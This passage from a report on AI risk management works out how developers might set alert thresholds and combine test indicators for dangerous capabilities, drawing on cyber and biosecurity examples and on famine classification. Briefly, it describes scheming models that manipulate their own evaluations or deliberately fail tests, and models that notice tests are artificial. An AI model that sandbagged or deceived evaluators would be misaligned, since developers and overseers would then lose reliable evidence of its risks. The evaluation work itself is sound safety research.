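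C_miss includes only the harm that an alert would have prevented. If the alert comes too late for safeguards to prevent half the harm, C_miss falls to $475 million and the probability needed to justify an alert rises to 9.5 percent. C_false depends on the response that the alert triggers. An extra week of testing costs little, so slight evidence is enough to justify an alert, but halting a release costs more and needs stronger evidence.

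The same rule determines which doubling time to use. A company that sizes its buffer with its median estimate accepts a 50 percent chance that progress will be faster and the safeguards late. If its costs imply a limit of 5 percent, it should use a doubling time short enough that it sees only a 5 percent chance of the true one being shorter. The company might think a doubling time of four months is most likely but set its threshold using 89 days.

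To apply the rule, a company also has to know how likely a model is to be dangerous if it tests positive, which depends on how common dangerous models are among those tested. If 2 percent of 1,000 models are dangerous, a test that detects 90 percent of dangerous models and gives false alarms for 10 percent of harmless ones will flag 18 of the 20 dangerous models and 98 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 18 of the 116 alerts, or about 16 percent, are correct.

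Most alerts from this fairly good test are therefore false, but the company in the example should still act on them, because a flagged model's 15 percent chance of being dangerous is well above the company's 5 percent limit. A model that passes the test has only about a 0.2 percent chance of being dangerous. If the company gives the 116 flagged models a second, independent test with the same error rates, 26 remain flagged, and about 62 percent of those alerts are true. But the two tests together miss almost four of the 20 dangerous models, instead of two. The second test adds much less if it shares the first one's flaws, for instance if both use puzzles that were in the training data.

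Nobody knows the true proportion of dangerous models, and it will change as models improve. If it rose from 2 to 20 percent, about 69 percent of the first test's alerts would be true. A team that had come to expect false alarms after years of them would then be relying on an outdated base rate.

Frequent testing shortens the buffer but adds opportunities for false alarms. If a harmless model has a 5 percent chance of triggering each check, ten independent checks have a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^10). The water-utility test, with its threshold of five successes in 100 attempts, has a false-alarm rate of almost exactly 5 percent per check. Raising the threshold to seven successes would reduce the chance of a false alarm over ten checks to about 4 percent, but each check would then miss a model at the capability threshold about 12 percent of the time, up from 2 percent.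 An inexpensive retest after each alert may be better than a higher threshold, provided the company decides in advance what the retest must show.

### What more testing can achieve

A well-placed threshold is of little use if the tests do not detect that an AI system has crossed it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modelled this problem mathematically in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They place all dangers on one scale of severity and assume that evaluators can order their tests along it. An AI system fails any test above its true level. Below that level, each part of the scale has a detection rate, which represents how well the tests there work. The evaluators estimate the danger as the highest level that any test has detected.

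If the detection rate is constant at *k*, and the system's true level is a distance *d* past a threshold, the probability that the evaluators have noticed the crossing is

1 − e^(−*kd*)

At the moment of crossing, *d* and the probability are both zero. The probability rises as the system becomes more dangerous, and it rises faster with better tests. In one simulation, Bova and colleagues compared two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other. Danger grew by one unit per period on a scale from 0 to 10, and the threshold was 5. The better set detected the crossing after an average of half a period. The weaker set missed it in just under 10 percent of cases and took an average of one and a half periods in the rest.

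They then assumed that evaluators had run out of resources to build good tests for dangers above level 6. The better set still missed only about 10 percent of crossings, but the weaker set missed 40 percent. When they moved the threshold into the poorly tested region, both sets missed more than 80 percent. A developer whose models already solve nearly all its hard tests is in a similar position.

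The formula also shows that a company can use a smaller buffer if it puts more effort into testing. For a 95 percent chance of noticing that a system has crossed the alert threshold before it reaches the danger threshold, the detection rate *k* times the width of the buffer must equal about 3. The two cases above correspond to detection rates of 2 and 0.5, which require buffers of 1.5 and 6 units. A buffer of 6 units is wider than the distance from zero to the danger threshold, so no alert threshold could compensate for tests that weak.

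Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near current capabilities and tests of more severe dangers. If evaluators test only near the current level, their underestimates accumulate, and they have no harder tests ready if capabilities suddenly accelerate. If they test only at the danger threshold, they see models fail repeatedly and cannot tell how fast the models are approaching it. The company may then delay its safeguards, or even cut its testing budget, because nothing seems to be happening. Starting late makes the work harder, since evaluators have to build the same tests in less time and with less knowledge of the trend.

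Competition can produce a more deceptive pattern. In another simulation, developers invest heavily in tests at first, then cut back under commercial pressure. The estimates grow more accurate for a while because the early tests still cover new systems. Accuracy then falls suddenly, just past the danger threshold, once systems outgrow those tests. Bova and colleagues also warn that a company facing a deadline may dismiss early warnings as false alarms and devote its remaining effort to justifying that decision.

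To keep the mathematics manageable, their model assumes there are no false alarms. Adding tests therefore always helps in the model, whereas in practice ten more checks may mainly produce more alerts about harmless systems. The model can show why coverage matters, but not how much testing is too much. They also looked at real evaluations and found it hard to infer detection rates from them, so companies cannot yet calculate their own *k*.

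### How well have forecasts sized the buffer?

Every buffer depends on a forecast of how fast capabilities will improve, even if the company just assumes that the recent trend will continue. AISI's estimates for cyberattacks show how quickly that assumption can fail. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, a figure the British government repeated in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and by May AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

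For the invented company, an eight-month doubling time puts the alert threshold at 24 hours. If the doubling time were actually 4.7 months, models would go from 24 hours to 40 hours in three and a half months instead of six. After a two-month wait for the next test, the engineers would have six weeks left to do four months of work.

AISI had checked that its February estimate did not depend on any single model. Leaving one out still gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But this check could not predict how the next model would change the estimate. AISI also had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

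Other measurements also indicate rapid growth, but at different rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which put the doubling time at 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks, at 80 percent reliability.

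These figures come from well-defined tasks that a computer can grade. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they exaggerate progress on real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of research task that models completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, a buffer based on benchmarks is too wide for dangers that depend on messy, long-running work, and the main drawback is false alarms. The objection is weaker for the parts of a cyberattack that have a clear result, such as breaking into a machine, though AISI concedes that its tests do not show how models would perform against defended systems.

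Doubling times may be getting shorter because companies use AI to develop AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. If a four-month doubling time halved, the alert threshold in the example would fall from 14 hours to 5. It would fall to about 10 hours at the low end of METR's range and to just under 2 at the high end. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful from the public report, so nobody outside the two organisations can narrow the range.

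The uncertainty also matters for Anthropic's own threshold, a sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with low confidence, which implies that AI contributed a speed-up of roughly 1.8 times. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. The gap between 1.8 and 2 is small compared with the range of 1.3 to 3, so the measurement cannot show whether Anthropic crossed the threshold.

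### Deciding in advance what counts as a surprise

A forecast can also help a company notice that its buffer is wrong. If evaluators write down the range of scores they expect from the next model, a score above that range is a reason to shorten the assumed doubling time and test again, even if the model is below the alert threshold. Without a written range, they can easily decide afterwards that they had expected the result.

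*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts of this kind. From 20 April to 11 May, the institute asked a panel to predict the longest task that any model would complete with 80 percent reliability on METR's test by the end of the year. The best model at the start of the survey managed 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. With more than seven months of the year left, models had made most of the progress that the panel expected by December.

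The experts' median forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months. Had they continued the 4.2-month trend from 1.5 hours, they would have predicted about 6 hours by December. Forecasters may have good reasons to expect a trend to slow, but a company using their forecast to set its alert threshold should know that it includes a slowdown. The experts' median date for an eight-hour task at the same reliability was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. If the 4.2-month trend continued from the Mythos result, it would reach eight hours in under six months.

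Other forecasters made similar errors. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that its author's mid-January prediction about METR's time horizon looked clearly too conservative by early March. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

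But forecasters do not always underestimate the speed of progress. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviewed predictions for 2025. Scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, rose faster than the forecasters as a group had expected, while some individuals predicted too much progress in software engineering and on the research tasks in RE-Bench. A company therefore needs a record of forecast errors for each kind of danger, because moving every forecast a year earlier would not correct them all.

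### Triggers that do not depend on a date

The largest forecasting error was in biology. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters when AI would match a top-performing team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most expected this to happen after 2030. The institute and the research group SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it already matched such a team in April 2025. A company that had planned to begin testing or building safeguards a year before the forecast date would have been at least four years late.

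The survey's median expert also put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI reached that score. This estimate does not depend on when AI reaches the score, so the wrong date does not invalidate it. A company could have used the estimate to set a trigger and begun preparing safeguards as soon as a model matched the virologists.

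The estimate could still be wrong about what the score means. The field had underestimated how soon models would answer difficult questions, but it overestimated how much they would help novices in the 2025 laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the trial's results came out, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27 percent of novices with language models would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2 percent did. The virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40 percent, compared with 16 percent for the superforecasters.

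The 65 participants who took a follow-up survey lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The survey also asked how they would estimate that risk if a later trial found different results. If 25 percent of novices succeeded with language models and 5 percent without, their median estimate would be 0.7 percent. Parry and colleagues recorded this judgement of how serious such a result would be before anyone had a reason to explain it away. A developer could do the same, and decide how to respond to each possible result before the trial begins.

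Sarma and colleagues recommend this use of forecasts more generally. Their report, initially drafted mostly by language models under human direction, treats forecasts as descriptions of situations to prepare for. They propose that decision-makers reconsider their plans when AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Both are observable in principle, although the second needs an agreed way to count. METR's template also includes dates, but as 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The 10th is the most useful for preparing safeguards, because it shows the early arrival that a company would otherwise miss.

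Conditional forecasts can also supply the losses used in the alert rule. In the institute's biosecurity survey, the median expert put the annual epidemic risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent with protection against jailbreaks and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the reduction would prevent about 850 expected deaths a year. A developer could include a figure like this in C_miss after subtracting the part that depends on the suppliers rather than its own safeguards. The figure would be rough. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the initial estimates of outbreak risk ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range, so a company should check whether it would still raise an alert if the estimate were much lower.

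## How should several indicators be combined into one rule?

A company that tracks a single score needs only one alert threshold, but most developers have several indicators, such as a quiz, a simulated attack, a trial with novices and expert judgement, and these often conflict. OpenAI and Google have people weigh the indicators case by case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommended that Google DeepMind also monitor indicators other than capabilities, which would give those people more to weigh. A company that instead fixes a rule in advance can estimate how often the rule will miss a dangerous model or raise a false alarm. The estimate depends on how reliable each indicator is and how often the indicators are wrong at the same time.

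### Counting, weighting and gates

Each indicator has its own threshold, and a result past the threshold is positive. Under the simplest rules, a company counts the positives and raises an alert if any one indicator is positive, only if all are, or if at least *k* of *n* are. A weighted score gives more reliable indicators more influence. An override raises an alert for one extreme result, regardless of the other results. In a sequence of gates, evaluators run a later test only if the model has passed an earlier one.

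Suppose a company has five indicators with independent errors. Each detects 80 percent of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 10 percent of harmless ones. For the override, also suppose each indicator gives an extreme result for 30 percent of dangerous models and 0.5 percent of harmless ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models detected | False alarms among harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.97% | 41% |
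| Two of five | 99.3% | 8.1% |
| Three of five | 94.2% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 73.7% | 0.05% |
| All five | 33% | 0.001% |
| Three of five, or one extreme result | 97.6% | 3.2% |
| One indicator as a gate, then two of the other four | 77.8% | 0.5% |

A dangerous model escapes the any-one rule only if all five indicators miss it, which has a probability of 0.2^5, or 0.03 percent. A harmless model avoids an alert only if all five are right about it, which has a probability of 0.9^5, or 59 percent. For a rule of at least *k* of *n*, the probability of an alert is the sum, for every *i* from *k* to *n*, of

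C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*)

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* indicators from *n*, and *p* is 0.8 for a dangerous model and 0.1 for a harmless one.

Requiring two or three positives out of five indicators produces fewer missed dangerous models and fewer false alarms than relying on a single indicator. To choose between the two rules, the company needs to know how common dangerous models are and how harmful each error is. A positive result is eight times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one (80 ÷ 10), so it multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by eight. A negative result multiplies them by 0.22 (20 ÷ 90). If 2 percent of models are dangerous, a model with two positives and three negatives has a 1.4 percent chance of being dangerous, and one with three positives and two negatives has a 34 percent chance. A company that raises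 an alert when this chance exceeds 5 percent should therefore require three positives. If 20 percent of models are dangerous, two positives are enough, because a model with two has a 15 percent chance of being dangerous.

Weighted scores apply the same arithmetic to indicators of unequal strength. Suppose 95 percent of dangerous models pass a biology quiz, but so do half of the harmless ones. A pass multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by only 1.9, while a failure divides them by ten. If a laboratory trial detects 60 percent of dangerous models with 2 percent false alarms, a positive result multiplies the odds by 30, but a negative result reduces them by only a little more than half. A company can add the logarithms of these factors and raise an alert when the total exceeds a threshold.

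The Chair-Varshney rule, which comes from engineering, combines signals from several detectors by weighting each according to its reliability. According to *IR-UWB Detection and Fusion Strategies using Multiple Detector Types* (2015), the rule minimises the overall probability of error, but it requires every detector's detection and false-alarm rates. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) explains that a plain count is equivalent when the detectors are independent and equally good; otherwise, people choose it for its simplicity. A plain count is reasonable for AI evaluations because nobody knows these rates well. Guessed weights would look more precise than they are, and a company that wanted to release its model could adjust them.

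The main weakness of counts and averages is that they can hide one alarming result. If a model scores 95 out of 100 on one indicator and 10 on the other four, its average is 27. Caputo, Campos and colleagues warn in *Risk Tiers* (2025) that capability evaluations may miss the risk from such "jagged" profiles. An override deals with this, with a moderate increase in false alarms. In the table, adding one to the three-of-five rule cuts misses from 5.8 to 2.4 percent and raises false alarms from 0.9 to 3.2 percent. Hospitals use scores of this kind to spot patients who are getting worse.

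### When indicators fail together

If the five indicators always agree, they give the company no more information than one would. Every counting rule, whether it requires one positive or five, then detects 80 percent of dangerous models and falsely flags 10 percent of harmless ones.

Even a partial overlap in the indicators' errors can greatly increase the share of dangerous models missed. Suppose that in one evaluation in ten, the evaluators fail to find the prompts and tools that bring out a dangerous model's abilities, so all five indicators miss it. In the other nine, the indicators err independently, and each still detects 80 percent of dangerous models across all ten. The any-one rule now misses 10 percent of dangerous models instead of 0.03 percent, and the three-of-five rule misses 11 percent instead of 6. Changing how many indicators must trigger cannot reduce the misses below 10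 percent.

False alarms can also have a common cause. If 5 percent of harmless models have seen the answers to all the tests in training, the all-five rule raises false alarms for at least 5 percent of harmless models instead of 0.001 percent.

AI evaluations share faults like these because the same team often writes the prompts, supplies the tools and runs every test on the same software. Two benchmarks may draw on the same public puzzles, and a model that detects that one test is artificial may detect it in the others. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) adds that evaluators' proxy tasks may be too narrow, and that models may perform much better in real use than in controlled tests. Repeating the same test does not fix any of these problems. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* treats several reports from one sensor as repeated decisions, not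 as additional sensors, and repeated runs of one benchmark should be treated the same way.

Scores on general benchmarks are correlated. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, analysed 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve of a leaderboard's main benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79 percent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variation across ten benchmarks and 156 models.

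But these figures do not show how often the tests make the same mistakes. Good tests should be correlated, since they should all give stronger models higher scores. In the worked example, if half the models were dangerous, two indicators with independent errors would still have a correlation of about 0.5. Zhu also found that about half the variation in the dominant factor tracked the models' release dates. To choose a rule, a company needs to know the correlation among dangerous models, which affects misses, and the correlation among harmless ones, which affects false alarms.

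*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives a formula for the probability that two tests both miss an infected animal. This probability is the product of their miss rates plus a covariance, which measures how much their misses tend to coincide. If two indicators each miss 20 percent of dangerous models, the probability that both miss the same model is 4 percent if their misses are independent and 20 percent if they always coincide. It is below 4 percent if one indicator tends to catch the models that the other misses. A company should therefore look for indicators that fail for different reasons.

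Some indicators may be at least partly independent of one another. Zhu found that several factors predicted results on a withheld benchmark better than one general index did, at least with the statistical methods that fitted best. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming benchmark and one for difficult general knowledge, though some of its correlations rest on as few as five models. The company can also make indicators more independent by having an outside team test the model with the team's own tasks, tools and prompts.

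Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose combining evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. The quality of elicitation could be one variable, with arrows to all five indicators. If the company then learned that its elicitation had been weak, all five negative results would count for less. Fully describing how five yes-or-no indicators behave together takes 62 probabilities without a network, 31 for dangerous models and 31 for harmless ones. If the indicators are independent, ten are enough. A network needs a number in between, but experts would have to guess many of the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating each guess as if it came from a certain number of past cases, so that real data gradually outweigh it. A company using this method would at least have to write down which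 faults its indicators share. Jackson and colleagues expect the first networks to be small and to cover only a few of the most critical thresholds.

### Matching the rule to the threat

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* sets out a method for working from test results to a threat model. (Irregular was formerly called Pattern Labs, whose practitioners devised the water-utility example.) Evaluators group their tests for one skill by difficulty, run each test several times and calculate the success rate at each level. The rate usually falls from nearly 100 percent on easy tests to almost zero on the hardest. The model's capability level is the highest difficulty before the rate drops below a preset cut-off, such as 10 percent. If a model succeeds in 95, 70, 30, 12 and 4 percent of attempts at levels one to five, a 10 percent cut-off puts it at level four and a 50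 percent cut-off puts it at level two. Irregular accepts that a single level discards information, but argues that decision-makers often need one number.

The threat model then determines which levels matter. An attacker can usually carry out a threat with any of several combinations of capabilities, each with its own minimum levels. A model poses the risk if it reaches every minimum level in at least one combination, so the rule uses that condition.

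An outsider who wants to wreck machines at a water utility might need a model that can write deceptive emails, exploit a vulnerability, move through the network and damage the machines. An insider is already on the network, so a model that can do the last two is enough. A model that can only write deceptive emails isn't enough for either attacker.

Developers' capability thresholds often take the same form. Jackson and colleagues' comparison shows that OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds for cyberattacks each contain two descriptions joined by "or". A company that averaged its evidence for the two would be using a different threshold from the one it published.

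A rule that requires several capabilities before it triggers should list only those that the attacker in the threat model could not get elsewhere. Even when harm requires every step of a process, the model doesn't need to be capable of every step, because a person, another model or downloadable software can supply a step it lacks.

The choice of rule matters most for a model that can do four of five necessary steps. If each of the five indicators measures one step, the three-of-five rule flags such a model 83 percent of the time, and the all-five rule flags it 4 percent of the time. Most alerts under the three-of-five rule are false alarms if nobody can supply the missing step, but if an attacker can easily supply it, the all-five rule misses nearly all the dangerous models.

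Measurement error also weakens the all-five rule. If each indicator detects 80 percent of the models that can do all five steps, all five indicators will be positive for only a third of those models. The company can compensate by lowering the line for each indicator. If each then detects 99 percent of capable models but gives false alarms for 40 percent of harmless ones, the all-five rule detects 95 percent of capable models with 1 percent false alarms. This is about as good as requiring three of five with the original lines. A company that requires every indicator to be positive should therefore set each line much lower than it would for a single test.

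Results for different dangers need separate rules, since a model that is weak in biology may still be dangerous at hacking. But under separate rules, a model could fall just below every alert threshold and still pose a large risk overall. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds little literature on whether traditional ways of adding up risks work for advanced AI, where the harms range from economic losses and deaths to the erosion of trust.

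### Cheap tests that order expensive ones

A conditional trigger can save most of the cost of testing. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) calls a capability threshold a tripwire and proposes pairing each one with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that evaluators could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, amateurs might use a model to complete safe laboratory work as difficult as making a weapon. For state cyberattacks, staff with the skills of a mid-level government programme might use a model to attempt attacks that only the best programmes have managed before, with cooperating organisations as the targets.

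Tests like these are too slow and expensive to run on every model. Karnofsky therefore suggests starting with cheaper tests of skills that a model would need for the limit eval, and moving on to harder tests only if it passes. A model that passes the limit eval might still lack the dangerous capability, but evaluators would have no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky argues that the company should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

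Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and 95 percent of dangerous models and 30 percent of harmless ones pass a cheap quiz. If evaluators run the limit eval only on models that pass, they test 313 models instead of 1,000. Suppose also that the limit eval detects 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones, and that its errors are independent of the quiz's. The two tests together then catch about 17 of the 20 dangerous models and flag about six harmless ones. Running the limit eval on every model would catch 18 dangerous models but flag about 20 harmless ones.

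*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) shows that testing in sequence gives the same error rates as running both tests on everyone and requiring two positives, but takes fewer tests. The usual order in public health is a highly sensitive test followed by a highly specific one, according to *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*. The order matters because a poor first test stops people who have the disease from getting the second, as *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) points out. If the quiz sent only 60 percent of dangerous models on to the limit eval, the two tests together would catch 54 percent, and even a perfect limit eval could not raise that above 60 percent.

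A model may fail the cheap quiz because the evaluators used it badly, or because it refused to answer. The company can check for this by running the expensive test on a random sample of models that failed the quiz. It can also use what Fanshawe and colleagues call the "believe the extreme" rule, under which a second test follows only if the first result is indeterminate. A very high score on the first test would then raise an alert at once, which saves time when the danger is most obvious.

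In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research divide the path to a dangerous capability into smaller steps. They borrow the idea from nuclear safety, where analysts trace how one event leads to another. They call the steps precursory capabilities, meaning skills without which the dangerous action would be impossible. To open a vault, for instance, a thief needs to know how locks work, and before that needs to be able to hold the tools. Pistillo and Stix propose that developers arrange these skills in zones leading up to a red line and inform government AI safety institutes as soon as a model acquires one of them.

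Their example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model would first have to be able to reason about itself and pursue goals. Later it would have to understand that people oversee it, then see why it might hide its aims, and then achieve its goals covertly. In the last zone, it could manipulate its own evaluations undetected.

If the skills are necessary, a model that lacks any one of them does not have the dangerous capability. Having an early skill is only weak evidence of the capability, since almost every model can pursue a goal, so an alert should depend on how far along the path a model has got. In the scheming example, however, a model in the last zone could deliberately fail the test for that zone, so a low score there does not rule out the capability.

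*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes a standard list of these capabilities for developers to use as triggers, and answers the objection that AI changes too fast for such a list. A formal international standard usually takes about three years, and experts may never agree on which capabilities lead to catastrophe. The paper suggests that companies start with the parts they already agree on, working through the Frontier Model Forum. The resulting list would give useful early warnings of some dangers but would be too incomplete to rule out others.

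### Conditions on safeguards and persistence

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* also gives a sample commitment, adapted from METR, that takes effect if a model plausibly has a listed capability while the company cannot demonstrate that the model is safe. A test result that requires one company to pause can therefore require nothing new of a company that already has good safeguards.

Considering safeguards makes sense when deciding on a response, but making the alert depend on them is risky. The company would have to judge its own safeguards before anyone else learned of the finding, and an overly generous judgement would prevent the alert. Safeguards can also fail later. Caputo and colleagues recommend reassessing a released model if someone discovers a new jailbreak or a skilled new attacker appears. This is much easier if the company has already recorded that the model is dangerous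 without safeguards. The finding should therefore always raise an alert, and the state of the safeguards should affect only the response.

Another condition is persistence, which means that a finding counts only if it recurs in successive models. Anthropic's threshold for AI research, for example, requires a sustained speed-up. For a single indicator with 80 percent detection and 10 percent false alarms, requiring two independent positives in a row reduces false alarms to 1 percent but also reduces detection to 64 percent. Waiting for a second model also delays the alert, so the company with a 40-hour danger point, a four-month doubling time and tests every two months would have to lower its alert threshold from 14 hours to 10.

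Successive models also share much of their training and testing, so a second positive result may only repeat an error in the first. Retesting the same model with new tasks is faster and provides better evidence. Requiring a result to persist is more useful for measures that fluctuate from month to month, such as the speed of research, and for deciding when to end an alert.

### Missing and conflicting results

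Some results may be missing on the planned release date because a laboratory trial is still under way or an outside team has not had access to the model. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* notes that a counting rule then needs a new threshold. If a company requires three positives out of five and treats one missing result as negative, it is requiring three out of the remaining four. Detection falls from 94 to 82 percent, and the company gains a reason to leave out the test that worries it most.

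A better rule is to count one missing result as positive until it arrives. Two positives from the other four then trigger an alert, which gives 97 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms. If two results are missing, any one positive from the remaining three would trigger an alert, and 27 percent of harmless models would be flagged. The evaluation is then incomplete, and the company should not treat the model as cleared.

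When two tests give conflicting results, evaluators should first check whether the tests measure the same thing. The virology test and the laboratory trial with novices measure different things, so each belongs in the rule for its own threat model.

If two results for the same ability conflict, the positive one should stand unless the test records show that it was a mistake, for example because the model copied the answer. Capability evaluations give only lower bounds, as Caputo and colleagues also note, so a low score on another test is not enough to cancel a positive result.

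### A specimen rule

The following rule is an illustration for the insider at the water utility, and its numbers are invented. No developer uses it.

1. Every two months, and before any release, evaluators give the newest model 20 short tasks in moving through a network. If it solves fewer than three, testing stops, except for one such model in ten, chosen at random. All other models get the full assessment.
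2. The full assessment has five indicators. Each is positive if its condition is met:
   - The model completes at least five of 100 attacks on the company's simulated network.
   - It completes an attack on a different network with no more than two hints from an expert.
   - Software developers without security training get further with the model than with a search engine, by a margin set in advance.
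   - An outside team gets the model to complete an attack, using its own tasks and tools.
   - Specialists who have not seen the scores read the test records and conclude that the insider could supply whatever the model lacked.
3. Two positives raise an alert. So do ten successes in the 100 attacks, whatever the other results.
4. One missing result counts as positive until it arrives. If two or more are missing, the company may not clear the model.
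5. A negative result does not cancel a positive one. Reviewers have seven days to show from the records that a positive was a mistake, and otherwise it stands.
6. After an alert, the head of security holds the release. The release may go ahead if the company already has safeguards that the outside team has tried and failed to get around. The company reports the alert in either case.
7. An alert based on completed results ends only after two successive full assessments, with new tasks, have raised none.

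The rule requires two positives instead of three because some of the indicators will share faults, and because a false alarm mainly wastes time. If the indicators were independent and each had a detection rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent, requiring two positives would give a detection rate of 99.3 percent and a false alarm rate of 8.1 percent. The override would raise both rates slightly. The real rates would be worse, and the company could roughly estimate them by applying the rule to older models whose abilities are now better known.

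Suppose a model solves 12 of the short tasks and completes seven of the 100 attacks. It needs five hints on the other network, the outside team makes no progress, and the specialists conclude that the insider could not fill the gaps. The trial with software developers is unfinished. The seven completed attacks and the unfinished trial count as two positives, so the head of security holds the release. If the trial finds no uplift, only one positive remains and the hold ends. If uplift reaches the preset margin, both positives are completed results, and the company needs tested safeguards before it can release the model.

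## What does famine classification show about thresholds?

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), created in 2004, is the scale that governments and aid agencies use to classify hunger. It has written thresholds, indicators that often conflict, and a review panel for its most serious finding. Analysts made more than 10,000 local assessments with it between 2017 and 2023, according to *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (Lentz, Baylis and colleagues, 2025). Outsiders can therefore study how its thresholds work in practice, which they can't yet do with thresholds for AI models.

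### Five phases and the 20 percent rule

In each country, a working group of analysts from government, UN agencies and aid organisations examines data on food, livelihoods, malnutrition and deaths. The group estimates how many people are in each phase and tries to reach a consensus. The table follows IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021).

| Phase | Condition of a household |
|---|---|
| 1. Minimal | Meets its essential needs without unusual measures |
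| 2. Stressed | Has just enough food but can't afford some other essentials |
| 3. Crisis | Goes short of food, or gets enough only by using up essential assets |
| 4. Emergency | Has large food gaps, or avoids them only by emergency measures such as selling off what it lives from |
| 5. Catastrophe (for a household) or Famine (for an area) | Has an extreme lack of food and has run out of ways to cope |

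An area's phase is the most severe one that at least 20 percent of its people have reached or passed. The manual calls for urgent action in Phase 3 and above.

This rule discards a lot of information. *Inside the black box*, a study of 1,849 assessments in 15 countries, gives an example. In one area, half the people are in Phase 1, 20 percent are in Phase 2, and 10 percent are in each of the other three phases. The area is classified as Phase 4 because 20 percent of its people are in Phase 4 or 5. In another area, 80 percent are in Phase 4 and 5 percent are in each of the other phases. This area is also classified as Phase 4, although 85 percent of its people are in Phase 4 or 5. Donors therefore need the population estimates as well as the phase.

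A famine classification also depends on where the hungriest people live. The World Peace Foundation's *Contemporary Famines and Near-Famines* (2024) lists 80,000 people in Phase 5 in South Sudan in early 2017, when the IPC found a famine there. Somalia had 214,000 people in Phase 5 in 2022 but no famine classification, because the classification requires enough of the worst cases in one area. The paper puts deaths from the crisis in Somalia at 43,000 that year.

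### When hunger counts as famine

An area is in famine if it meets three criteria:

- At least 20 percent of households have an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30 percent of children under five are acutely malnourished, judged by their weight for their height.
- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

Analysts leave out deaths from injuries. If the overall death rate is slightly below the threshold of two per 10,000, but the threshold is within the survey's margin of error, they can instead use the death rate among children under five, which has a threshold of four per 10,000.

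The IPC accepts weaker evidence in some circumstances, because requiring firm proof of all three criteria would miss famines in places where measurements are poor. For a classification with "solid evidence", analysts normally need reliable direct data on all three. The IPC (2024) also describes famine with "reasonable evidence", which indicates the same severity. This classification requires clear evidence that an area has crossed two of the thresholds, and a judgement from the wider evidence that it has probably crossed the third.

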